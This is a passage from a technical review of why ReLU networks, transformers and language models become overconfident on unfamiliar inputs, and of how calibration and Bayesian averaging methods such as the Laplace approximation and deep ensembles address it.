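Multiplying an image by 8.1 pushes most of its pixel values above the maximum for a valid image. For the second row, Hein and colleagues clipped those values back into the valid range, and the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on nearly all of the images. The clipped images are valid but strange, since at a factor of 8.1 clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum.

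Hein and colleagues also ran the test on networks they had trained to be unsure on noise. The median factor rose to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. Training can evidently move the confident region very far away, though not reliably. The theorem still applies to all these networks.

Multiplying every pixel by the same number is an artificial way to make an input unfamiliar. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the result to inputs in which a single feature grows and the rest stay the same. This is closer to errors that can occur in a table of medical measurements, such as a value entered in the wrong unit. The extension requires slightly stronger conditions. In the final region, the matrix $V$ must contain no zeros, and the growing feature must affect each class's logit differently.

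They also proved that the usual uncertainty scores computed from several ReLU networks settle at fixed values as the feature grows. Suppose five networks each assign nearly 100% probability to one class far from the training data, three to class A and two to class B. Their average probability for class A will stay near 60% however far the input moves. If all five predict class A, the average approaches 100%. At that distance, the score depends on whether the networks happen to disagree in that direction, and moving farther away barely changes it.

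### Straight lines in regression

When a ReLU network predicts a number, its predictions also eventually follow a straight line along every ray, and in practice the line starts early. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which networks were trained on several curved functions and straight lines were fitted to their predictions just outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. The finite number of regions guarantees only that the predictions become linear eventually. Xu and colleagues also proved how quickly the slope settles for networks with one hidden layer, in an idealised setting with infinitely many hidden units and infinitely small training steps. At distance $t$ from the origin, the slope differs from its final value by an amount roughly proportional to $1/t$.

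Linear extrapolation can be correct if the true relationship is linear, but the training data must also cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, networks extrapolated linear functions well with such coverage and much worse when some features had only taken positive values during training. They failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

Suppose a network has learned $y = x^2$ from examples between −1 and 1, and beyond $x = 1$ it continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, which is 2. At $x = 5$ it predicts 9, while the true value is 25.

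Training the network to output a variance as well doesn't solve this, because the network extrapolates the variance too. Networks often output the logarithm of the variance, to keep the variance positive, and this logarithm also continues in a straight line. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 0.1 at $x = 1$ and halves with every unit of $x$, the error bar at $x = 5$ is about 0.006, although the prediction is wrong by 16. If the noise instead doubles with every unit, the error bar grows to 1.6, which is still only a tenth of the error. Both error bars follow the trend in the noise, which contains no information about the error in the mean.

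### Most unfamiliar inputs are not far away

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie in a fixed range. A photograph of a horse is unfamiliar to a classifier of cats, chickens and dogs, but its pixels are no brighter than those in photographs of these animals. The ray through the horse photograph may enter its last region well outside the range of valid images. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that networks are overconfident on ordinary unfamiliar images, which requires separate evidence.

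Some of that evidence shows confidence falling on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on inputs such as blurred photographs, sketches of familiar objects, and reviews by new customers. The more the inputs differed from the training data, the closer the predictions generally came to a constant, roughly the one that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that constant is the overall class frequencies, which is a very unsure prediction. For a network that predicts a mean and a variance, it is the average outcome with a wide error bar, so the learned variance tended to grow on unfamiliar inputs, unlike in the first version of the example above.

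Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the signal inside the network. The later layers respond strongly to the few combinations of features that mattered in training. An unfamiliar input tends to match those combinations poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. Eventually the constants each layer adds make up most of the output.

This is compatible with the theorem because the two results concern different changes to the input. Kang and colleagues changed the content of an image while keeping its pixel values in a similar range. Along a ray, the content stays the same but the scale grows, so the signal eventually outweighs the constants. The same network could be unsure about a sketch of a dog and certain about a photograph whose pixel values have been multiplied by 100.

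A shift towards the cautious answer may also be too small to prevent overconfidence. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues averaged 95% confidence on its own test images and 80% on house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the trend, in which predictions moved away from the constant answer. This happened with images deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier, and with randomly speckled face photographs given to a network that predicts age. The network predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Their text experiment is weaker evidence than the rest, because they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had classified wrongly, and models are often less confident when they are wrong.

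### Other activations

The logits of a tanh network are bounded, because tanh, an older activation function, only outputs values between −1 and 1. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that a tanh network's output approaches a constant as the input moves farther in any fixed direction. A tanh classifier's confidence therefore levels off below 100%, but it can still be very high, and nothing makes the class probabilities more equal far from the training data.

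Many newer networks use smooth versions of ReLU, such as GELU and Swish. Ziyin and colleagues argue that their proof of linear extrapolation carries over to Swish and any other continuous activation that approaches ReLU for large inputs. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their own theorem covers GELU, and Rocha and colleagues caution that the extension isn't automatic. When Rocha and colleagues measured a trained GELU network, its error grew without levelling off on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other. This is expected if some units grow to the left and others to the right, as they can in a ReLU network.

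### Normalisation and transformers

Layer normalisation changes the behaviour more than a smooth activation does. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, which removes most of the effect of the input's scale. After training, batch normalisation applies the same fixed rescaling to every input, so it doesn't remove this effect, and a ReLU network that uses it is still piecewise affine.

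Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, analysed infinitely wide regression networks trained to convergence. They found that without layer normalisation, the average prediction over random starting weights grows without limit far from the data for some training sets, whereas a single normalised layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set. This guarantee depends on how the network is trained, because they also found that some weights fit the data equally well and still give arbitrarily large outputs.

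The bound helped when Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation in a measure of protein structure, compared with 31% for the same network without it. On familiar proteins, the difference was at most two percentage points. However, the researchers note that a bounded prediction will be wrong if the true trend continues beyond the training data.

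Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, normalise at many points, but most of these steps don't bound the output. Each block adds its result to a running total that bypasses the normalisation, so a large input can pass through. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) proved that the output is bounded if the model normalises the total just before the last step, as standard transformers do. The researchers trained transformers to infer a polynomial from a few example points and predict its value at a new one. When the true values went well beyond the training range, the predictions levelled off at fixed limits. Transformers trained without the final normalisation had no such limit, but their errors still grew sharply.

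Bounded logits prevent a classifier's confidence from converging to 100%, but they may still allow it to come very close. If the last layer has 256 values and the normalisation has no extra scaling, the normalised vector has a length of at most 16. If the output weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the logit gap can then reach 16, which corresponds to a confidence of 99.99999%.

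A much tighter bound would make a language model useless. *nGPT* (2024) describes a transformer that normalises its internal vectors to length one, which keeps every logit between −1 and 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the most probable token could then have a probability of at most about 0.015%. The model therefore multiplies the logits by a scale learned in training, which allows it to make confident predictions.

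## How overconfident are trained networks on unfamiliar inputs in practice?

Trained networks are usually less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, but still more confident than their accuracy justifies. How overconfident they are varies a lot. Most of the early evidence comes from small classifiers. Large image models are much better calibrated than these, as are language models until the last stages of their training.

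### The early evidence

In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed that image classifiers can assign high-confidence labels to pictures in which people recognise nothing. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that modern networks, unlike those from a decade before, were poorly calibrated even on familiar test images, and that larger networks tended to be worse calibrated. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate as the test data move further from the training data. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues describe such work as suggesting that larger and more accurate models tend to be worse calibrated.

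Hein and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 91% of CIFAR-10 test images. They then measured its confidence on images of classrooms, house numbers and noise, none of which belong to its ten classes. A classifier that cannot distinguish between the classes for an image should assign each class a probability of 10%.

| Images | Average confidence | Less confident than on a familiar image | Pass the filter |
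|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 95% | – | 95% |
| Classrooms | 74% | 87% | 67% |
| House numbers | 80% | 85% | 78% |
| Blurred noise | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 3.5% | 100% |

The third column shows how often the classifier is less confident on a random unfamiliar image than on a random familiar one, so 50% would be no better than chance. The last column shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that would pass a confidence threshold low enough to keep 95% of the familiar images. For the house numbers, 78% would pass.

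Hein and colleagues made the adjusted noise by changing each pixel by up to 30% of its range to raise the network's confidence as much as possible. The result still looks like noise to a person. These images show how overconfident a network can be on inputs chosen to maximise its confidence. The inputs in the other rows were not chosen this way.

The numbers also depend on the training task. A classifier of handwritten digits averaged only 46% confidence on noise. A CIFAR-100 classifier averaged 57% on images of house numbers, but it was often unsure about CIFAR-100 test images too, so when a house number was paired with a test image, it was less confident on the house number only 71% of the time.

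### High confidence, wrong confidence and poor ranking

People who call a network overconfident on unfamiliar inputs may mean that its confidence is high, that its confidence is wrong, or that it fails to rank unfamiliar inputs as less certain than familiar ones. These failures often occur together, but they don't have to.

High confidence far from the data can be correct. Grefsrud and colleagues trained ReLU networks on two classes of points in a plane, mostly within a distance of 20 from the origin. At distances of 80 and more, the networks gave one class a probability of nearly 100%. In one dataset, this near-certainty was correct because the logit of the true probability grows linearly with distance, as a ReLU network's logit does. The researchers also drew both classes from the same distribution, which made the correct probability 50% everywhere. Most of the networks gave probabilities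 far from the data that varied greatly with the direction and the training settings.

Confidence, high or low, is wrong when it differs from the share of correct answers. The digit classifier's 46% confidence on noise is too high, because noise contains no digit and every answer is therefore wrong. But the classifier is less confident on the noise than on the digit in 99.8% of noise-digit pairs, so a simple confidence threshold would catch nearly all of the noise.

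Fixing one of these failures may not fix another. In a two-class classifier, temperature scaling can make the average confidence match the accuracy, but it never changes how inputs rank by confidence, so a classifier that is more confident on an unfamiliar input than on a familiar one will stay that way at every temperature. Someone who acts on a stated probability of 90% needs that number to be accurate, but a rule that labels the most uncertain candidates depends mainly on their ranking.

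### Large image models

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families, mostly on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on altered versions of it. Several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated. Two vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images, had error rates of 19.4% and 11.8% and calibration errors of 0.010 and 0.017. Within most families, the larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs but stayed better calibrated on blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted ones. The 2017 pattern therefore mostly reversed on unfamiliar images.

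The 2019 pattern held but was weaker. Most of the models were slightly overconfident on ordinary photographs and became more overconfident as the corruption increased, though vision transformers deteriorated more slowly than most. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) also reports a lower calibration error for a vision transformer than for an older convolutional network when the brightness of test images changes by up to 50%.

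Differences this small need some caution. Minderer and colleagues found that for one family of models, changing the number of bins used to measure calibration reversed whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated. The differences also matter less than accuracy in some uses. When a model could decline to answer for a fixed penalty, the more accurate of two models usually had the lower total penalty, even if the other was better calibrated.

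Some newer image models are underconfident on familiar photographs. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, which implies an average confidence of about 77% if the error is all underconfidence. On a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the originals, the calibration errors of these three models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while those of three older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

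Underconfidence on familiar images can explain why the newer models are well calibrated on unfamiliar ones, without assuming that they detect unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar images lower accuracy more than they lower confidence, which brings an underconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy. A model that is right 86% of the time with 77% confidence becomes perfectly calibrated if a shift reduces both numbers to 70%. Hekler and colleagues tested this by first removing the underconfidence with temperature scaling on ordinary photographs. On the most heavily corrupted images, EVA's calibration error was then 0.034 higher than without the correction.

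Minderer and colleagues had seen the same effect in an older family of models and suspected that label smoothing caused it. Label smoothing lowers the training target for the correct class from 100% to something like 90%. In their experiments, it improved calibration at some particular level of corruption. But after temperature scaling, the models trained without it were better calibrated at every level. Hekler and colleagues leave open what made the newer models underconfident.

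The advantage of the newer models also seems to depend on their training data. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, calibration error rose along with the error rate, as it does in older networks. They therefore attribute the robustness on ImageNet to extensive pretraining on similar images rather than to the architecture. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not vary the pretraining.

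Nearly all of these tests use unusual pictures of objects the models were trained to recognise, so they provide little evidence about confidence on objects outside the list of classes. A classifier of cats, chickens and dogs can be well calibrated on blurred dogs and still be highly confident when given a horse, for which none of its answers can be correct.

### Language models before and after post-training

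Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text by minimising cross-entropy, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions, usually by having it imitate example answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that score well on automatic checks.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open models before and after post-training. It uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and takes each model's confidence directly from the probabilities of the answer letters.

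| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

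Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated, and the average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The smaller Gemma model had an error of 0.42, the same as a model that was certain of every answer and right on 58% of them would have. About five sixths of the average increase came from switching to the post-trained model, and the rest from also putting the question in chat format.

When prompted to state their confidence, the post-trained models were still generally worse calibrated than the base models. Stated confidence in an answer was also higher when it appeared as the model's own reply than when the same answer appeared as the user's suggestion, although this is irrelevant to whether the answer is correct. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked.

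One reason for the change is that rewarding correct answers favours certainty. Suppose the evidence gives two possible answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model assigns them those probabilities. If training instead gives one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, answering in those proportions scores $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ points on average, while always giving the first answer scores 0.60. The model therefore does best by putting all its probability on the first answer. Saying "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use this kind of scoring.

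Calibration errors can be much larger on harder questions. *BAS* (2026) reports that they were typically 60–90% for five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model can be overconfident by 60 percentage points only if at most 40% of its answers are right, so the models mostly didn't know these facts but expressed high confidence anyway. Adjusting the confidence on held-out questions from the same set reduced the errors to a few percent, though such an adjustment may fail on different questions.

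On mathematics problems, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured calibration errors above 0.3 for every model it evaluated. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers made the overconfidence worse. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that problems needing written reasoning are difficult even for base models because training can correct the probability of an answer only if the model can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up with that answer. A model can do this when asked for the capital of France, but not for a long calculation.

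### What these results imply for maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood doesn't make every network overconfident. Language models are pretrained by maximum likelihood on a huge scale, and base models are fairly well calibrated on questions they can answer directly. This fits what Błasiok and colleagues expect of models that see most of their data about once.

Some of the overconfidence may come from maximum likelihood training on a small dataset, where theory predicts it, so the evidence doesn't quite support blaming post-training alone. Imitating example answers is also maximum likelihood, on far less data than pretraining. *BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence of overconfidence after both imitation and reinforcement learning, and the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues doesn't separate the two.

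The image results are less clear. Minderer and colleagues pretrained the same network on 1.3 million, 13 million and 300 million images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet. After temperature scaling, its calibration error was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. More pretraining data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration, so the amount of data can't fully explain the differences between old and new image models.

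None of this shows that a point estimate is safe on unfamiliar inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. Few multiple-choice questions are unlike anything in the data of a model trained on most of the public internet, so these benchmarks mainly test calibration on familiar inputs. A model of alloys or drug molecules trained on a few hundred measurements is much more likely to be used on inputs unlike its training data.

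### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs tend to drift towards a constant, cautious answer. This is the main evidence against the view that networks are wildly overconfident on such inputs. To compare very different datasets, they measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it always succeeds. Across eight datasets, the distance between the predictions and the constant answer generally shrank as this score rose. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

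The drift occurs because the signal shrinks inside the network, leaving mostly the constants that each layer adds. Kang and colleagues tested what these constants produce on their own by setting the signal to zero near the end of networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10. The output was close to the constant answer.

The size of the drift depends strongly on how much of the signal each layer loses. As an invented example, suppose a familiar input produces a logit gap of 5 between two classes, which is a confidence of 99.3%, and the constants favour neither class. If each of five layers passes on only 60% of the usual signal, the gap shrinks to 0.39 and the confidence to 60%. If each layer passes on 90%, the gap is still 2.95 and the confidence 95%. In the second case, the drop is too small to give much protection to anyone who relies on the confidence.

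Kang and colleagues also give a partial theory. They show that in deep ReLU networks without bias terms, trained in very small steps, each layer comes to respond almost entirely to a single direction as the network gets deeper and wider. If an input's representation has almost no component in that direction at any one layer, the network's output is close to zero. If the last layer has a bias term, its value depends on the class balance among the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so it matches the overall class frequencies only if those examples are representative of the training set.

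This theory covers only inputs of length at most 1, so it doesn't conflict with the theorem about ReLU networks, which is about inputs that grow without limit. In a network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 100 also multiplies every logit by 100. An unfamiliar image with a logit gap of 0.1 gets a confidence of 52%, but scaling it up by 100 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%. Scale also helps explain the near-certainty that Grefsrud and colleagues found, because their inputs lay many times farther out than the training data. Those inputs had only two coordinates, whereas Kang and colleagues restrict their claim to inputs with many dimensions.

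The exceptions support the proposed mechanism. On the altered digits and speckled faces for which predictions moved away from the constant, the signal inside the network was larger than usual. But this means nobody can tell from an input's unfamiliarity alone whether confidence will rise or fall. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when the drift will occur or how strong it will be.

The drift is mainly evidence that confidence can rank inputs by familiarity. If confidence falls as inputs become less familiar, a network can separate many unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, as the classifier of Hein and colleagues did in 85% of pairs with house numbers. But the confidence may still be wrong, and decisions based on it may not be cautious.

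Kang and colleagues tested this with a task in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining to answer earns 0. A standard classifier almost never declined, however unfamiliar the images were, because declining is never the correct label in its training data and so isn't part of the constant answer that networks drift towards on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues then trained a network to predict the points for each option. With ten equally common classes, naming any one class earns an average of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ points, so a network whose predictions drift towards the averages will decline. This network declined more often as the images became less familiar, and lost far fewer points than the classifier.

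The standard classifier could also decline to answer whenever its confidence is too low. With these points, answering scores better on average than declining only when confidence is above 80%. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues averaged 80% confidence on house numbers, so it would probably still have answered many of them.

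## Does averaging over many possible networks correct the overconfidence?

Averaging over many networks usually reduces overconfidence, but it doesn't reliably make a model unsure on unfamiliar inputs. Computing the posterior predictive exactly requires integrating over every possible set of weights, which is infeasible for a network with millions of weights. Practical methods approximate the integral, so their error bars depend on the approximation as well as on the data and the prior.

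### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation takes an ordinary trained network and places a Gaussian distribution around its weights. For a two-class classifier with a single logit $f(x)$, it works like this:

1. Train with weight decay to get the MAP weights $\hat{w}$.
2. Compute the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood at $\hat{w}$. It measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away in each direction.
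3. Approximate the posterior by a Gaussian with mean $\hat{w}$ and covariance $\Sigma = (H + I/\tau^2)^{-1}$, where $\tau^2$ is the prior variance. Directions in which the fit quickly gets worse have a small variance, and directions that don't affect the fit keep the variance of the prior.
4. Treat the logit as a linear function of the weights near $\hat{w}$. Its distribution is then Gaussian too. The mean $m$ is the logit at the fitted weights, and the variance is $v = g^\top \Sigma g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights.
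5. Average the logistic function $s$ over this distribution to get the predicted probability.

The average in step 5 has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. This function is S-shaped like the logistic function, and if we stretch it so that both have the same slope at zero, we get $s(z) \approx \Phi(z\sqrt{\pi/8})$. For a logit $a$ and a standard Gaussian variable $Z$, $\Phi(a\sqrt{\pi/8})$ is the probability that $Z - a\sqrt{\pi/8}$ is negative. When $a$ is itself Gaussian, this difference is Gaussian with mean $-m\sqrt{\pi/8}$ and variance $1 + \pi v/8$. The probability that it is negative is therefore $\Phi\big(m\sqrt{\pi/8}\,/\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}\big)$. Using the approximation again in reverse gives

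$$p \approx s\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

The square root acts as a temperature that varies by input. It never changes the sign of the logit, so the classifier's predicted classes and accuracy stay the same.

We can check the formula on the earlier classifier with one weight and two training examples. With a prior variance of 1, the fitted weight is 0.67 and the Laplace approximation gives it a standard deviation of 0.83. At $x = 10$, the formula gives 78%, close to the exact posterior average of 79%.

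A network with a million weights has a trillion second derivatives, so practical versions simplify the matrix. The last-layer version treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain. The diagonal version covers all layers but ignores correlations between weights, while the Kronecker-factored version approximates the correlations within each layer. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Kristiadi and colleagues fitted the last-layer version in 23 seconds. Predicting the test set took 1.2 seconds without it, 1.7 seconds with it, and 151 seconds with the Kronecker-factored version.

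### Confidence far from the data

In the outermost linear region of a ReLU network, the logit grows in proportion to distance. Its standard deviation does too, because the same uncertain weights multiply a larger input. If the logit grows by $a$ per unit of distance and its standard deviation by $b$, the softened logit at distance $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{\alpha a}{\sqrt{1 + \pi \alpha^2 b^2/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{a}{b\sqrt{\pi/8}}$$

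The limit is finite, so confidence no longer approaches 100%. In the earlier example, the logit grew by 0.5 per unit:

| Distance | Point estimate | Standard deviation grows by 0.25 per unit | Standard deviation grows by 1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.999999998 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

Neither limit is one half, the probability that complete ignorance would require. At great distances, nearly every plausible set of weights gives a near-certain prediction, so the average is the share of those sets that favour the winning class. For a standard deviation of 0.25 per unit, that share is about 98%, slightly more than the formula's 96%.

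Kristiadi and colleagues proved that this works for two-class ReLU networks in general. If only the last layer is uncertain, with mean weights $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the limit of the confidence is at most

$$s\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance in any direction. If all layers are uncertain, the bound is

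$$s\left(\frac{\lVert u \rVert}{s_{\min}(J)\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the slope of the logit in the outermost region, and $J$ contains the derivatives of $u$ with respect to the weights. The smallest singular value of $J$, $s_{\min}(J)$, measures how much the weights affect $u$ in the least sensitive direction. This version requires at least as many weights as input features.

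Both results are upper bounds that can be too loose to be useful. If the last-layer weights have length 5 and the smallest variance is 0.01, the bound is $s(80)$, which is effectively 100%. The theorems also hold for any Gaussian with some variance in every direction, whether or not it reflects the data. When Kristiadi and colleagues tried one with the same variance in all directions, confidence far from the training data stayed below 100%, but predictions near the data were poor. A limit below 100% is therefore weak evidence that a model's uncertainty is accurate.

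Their experiments included classifiers with ten or more classes, which the theorems don't cover. On noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 98.7% confident and the last-layer version was 17.4% confident. When the classifier was trained on handwritten digits instead, the last-layer version was still 99.9% confident on such noise, possibly because its posterior variances were too small, while the Kronecker-factored version was 55.6% confident. These tests favour the method somewhat, because the researchers had chosen the prior variance partly to make confidence low on unscaled noise.

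The results on ordinary unfamiliar images are more informative. On house numbers, the last-layer version lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%, but it hardly improved how well confidence separated house numbers from familiar images. When a house number was paired with a familiar image, the classifier was less confident on the house number in 95.8% of pairs without averaging and 96.4% with it.

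### Variance that grows faster

The same researchers, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), later found a way to bring the limit down to one half in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They trace the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of hidden units, which means that the network has a last bend, beyond which there are no others whose size could be uncertain.

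Suppose instead that there are infinitely many bends, spread evenly from zero outwards, and that each changes the slope by an independent random amount. At position $x$, a bend at $c$ has an effect proportional to $x - c$. Adding up the variances of all the bends between 0 and $x$ gives

$$\sigma^2 \int_0^x (x - c)^2\, dc = \frac{\sigma^2 x^3}{3}$$

where $\sigma^2$ sets the size of the random changes. The method adds a Gaussian process with this cubic variance to a network that already has a Gaussian posterior. The mean logit still grows in proportion to distance, but the standard deviation now grows like distance to the power 1.5. The softened logit therefore shrinks to zero, and the confidence tends to one half with two classes and to $1/K$ with $K$ classes.

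Confidence can approach this limit slowly. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.25 per unit, adding a variance of 0.01 times the distance cubed gives a confidence of 0.86 at distance 10, 0.76 at distance 40 and still 0.56 at distance 1,000.

The extra variance is negligible near the origin, where the method assumes the centred and rescaled training data lie. It therefore barely affects predictions on familiar inputs, but it also does little to reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs in the same range, such as the horse photograph. To handle these, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the Gaussian process to the network's internal representation of the input. The added uncertainty comes from the model's design rather than from the data, so confidence falls with distance even where the pattern in the data continues.

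### Ensembles, dropout and sampling

A deep ensemble approximates the posterior by a few of its peaks, usually five or ten, without the spread around each one. The method is simple, but training ten networks takes about ten times as long as training one.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. During training, dropout sets randomly chosen hidden units to zero, which makes the network less reliant on any single unit. Dropout is normally switched off for predictions, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times and averages the results. In effect, it approximates the posterior over the weights by a distribution in which each unit's outgoing weights are either at their trained values or zero.

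Mean-field variational inference trains a mean and a variance for every weight, so that the resulting Gaussian is as close as possible to the posterior. "Mean-field" refers to the assumption that all the weights are independent.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior itself. It treats the weights as the position of a particle that moves across the loss surface and receives random pushes. In the long run, the particle visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. Researchers therefore usually judge the other methods against it, but it is so slow that they mostly use it on small networks.

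Even a long sampling run may visit only a tiny part of the possible weights, but this often doesn't matter. Rügamer (2026) explains why for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so a network with ten different units has about 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. A sampler that takes small, smooth steps will almost surely stay in one arrangement, but the others would give the same predictions.

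A network with more units than it needs can also split one unit into two. If one copy has all its weights multiplied by $\sqrt{c}$ and the other by $\sqrt{1-c}$, their contributions are $c$ and $1-c$ times the original and add up to the same function. The weight decay penalty also stays the same, so even unlimited data can't narrow the posterior to a single set of weights.

In Rügamer's experiments with 64 to 16,384 training examples, the predictions converged to the true function as the data grew, while the overall spread of the weights stayed about the same. A wide posterior over weights is therefore no evidence of wide error bars, which depend only on how much the functions disagree. The analysis deliberately leaves out shifts between training and test data, and functions that agree on the training data can still differ on inputs those data don't cover.

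### How well do these methods detect unfamiliar images?

The largest recent comparison shows modest gains from averaging. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on images from outside the training classes. Each percentage below is how often a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. "Near" images resemble the training images more than "far" ones do.

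| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.7% | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 78.8% | 80.3% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.3% | 78.0% | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| Variational Bayesian network | 74.8% | 77.8% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Laplace approximation | 78.5% | 82.1% | 86.8% | 90.1% |
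| Deep ensemble | 78.3% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.2% |

The deep ensemble beat the single network in all four columns, by at most about four percentage points. The Laplace approximation helped on ImageNet but did slightly worse than the single network on CIFAR-10. Dropout and the variational network never did better than the single network. Temperature scaling, which involves no averaging, achieved part of the gain on ImageNet. It can change how images rank when there are more than two classes.

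The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It takes the lowest and highest probabilities the networks give each class, and scores an image by how much the uncertainty could vary within those ranges. On far CIFAR-10 images, changing the score in this way improved the result by 2.4 points, more than the 1.6 points gained from training ten networks instead of one.

A poorly chosen score can also discard useful information from an ensemble. When Hofman and colleagues scored only the networks' disagreement about the most likely class, the deep ensemble's result on unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 79.9%. All ten networks chose the same class for most images, familiar or not, so the score for those images was zero.

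These tests measure only ranking, not whether the confidence is right. Grefsrud and colleagues examined the uncertainty itself by testing four neural network methods, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, on three synthetic datasets. All four were reasonably well calibrated near the data, but none consistently gave higher uncertainty where data were lacking. They warn against generalising beyond their datasets, though the result agrees with the short error bars that an ensemble gave on fluorine compounds.

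### False certainty between clusters of data

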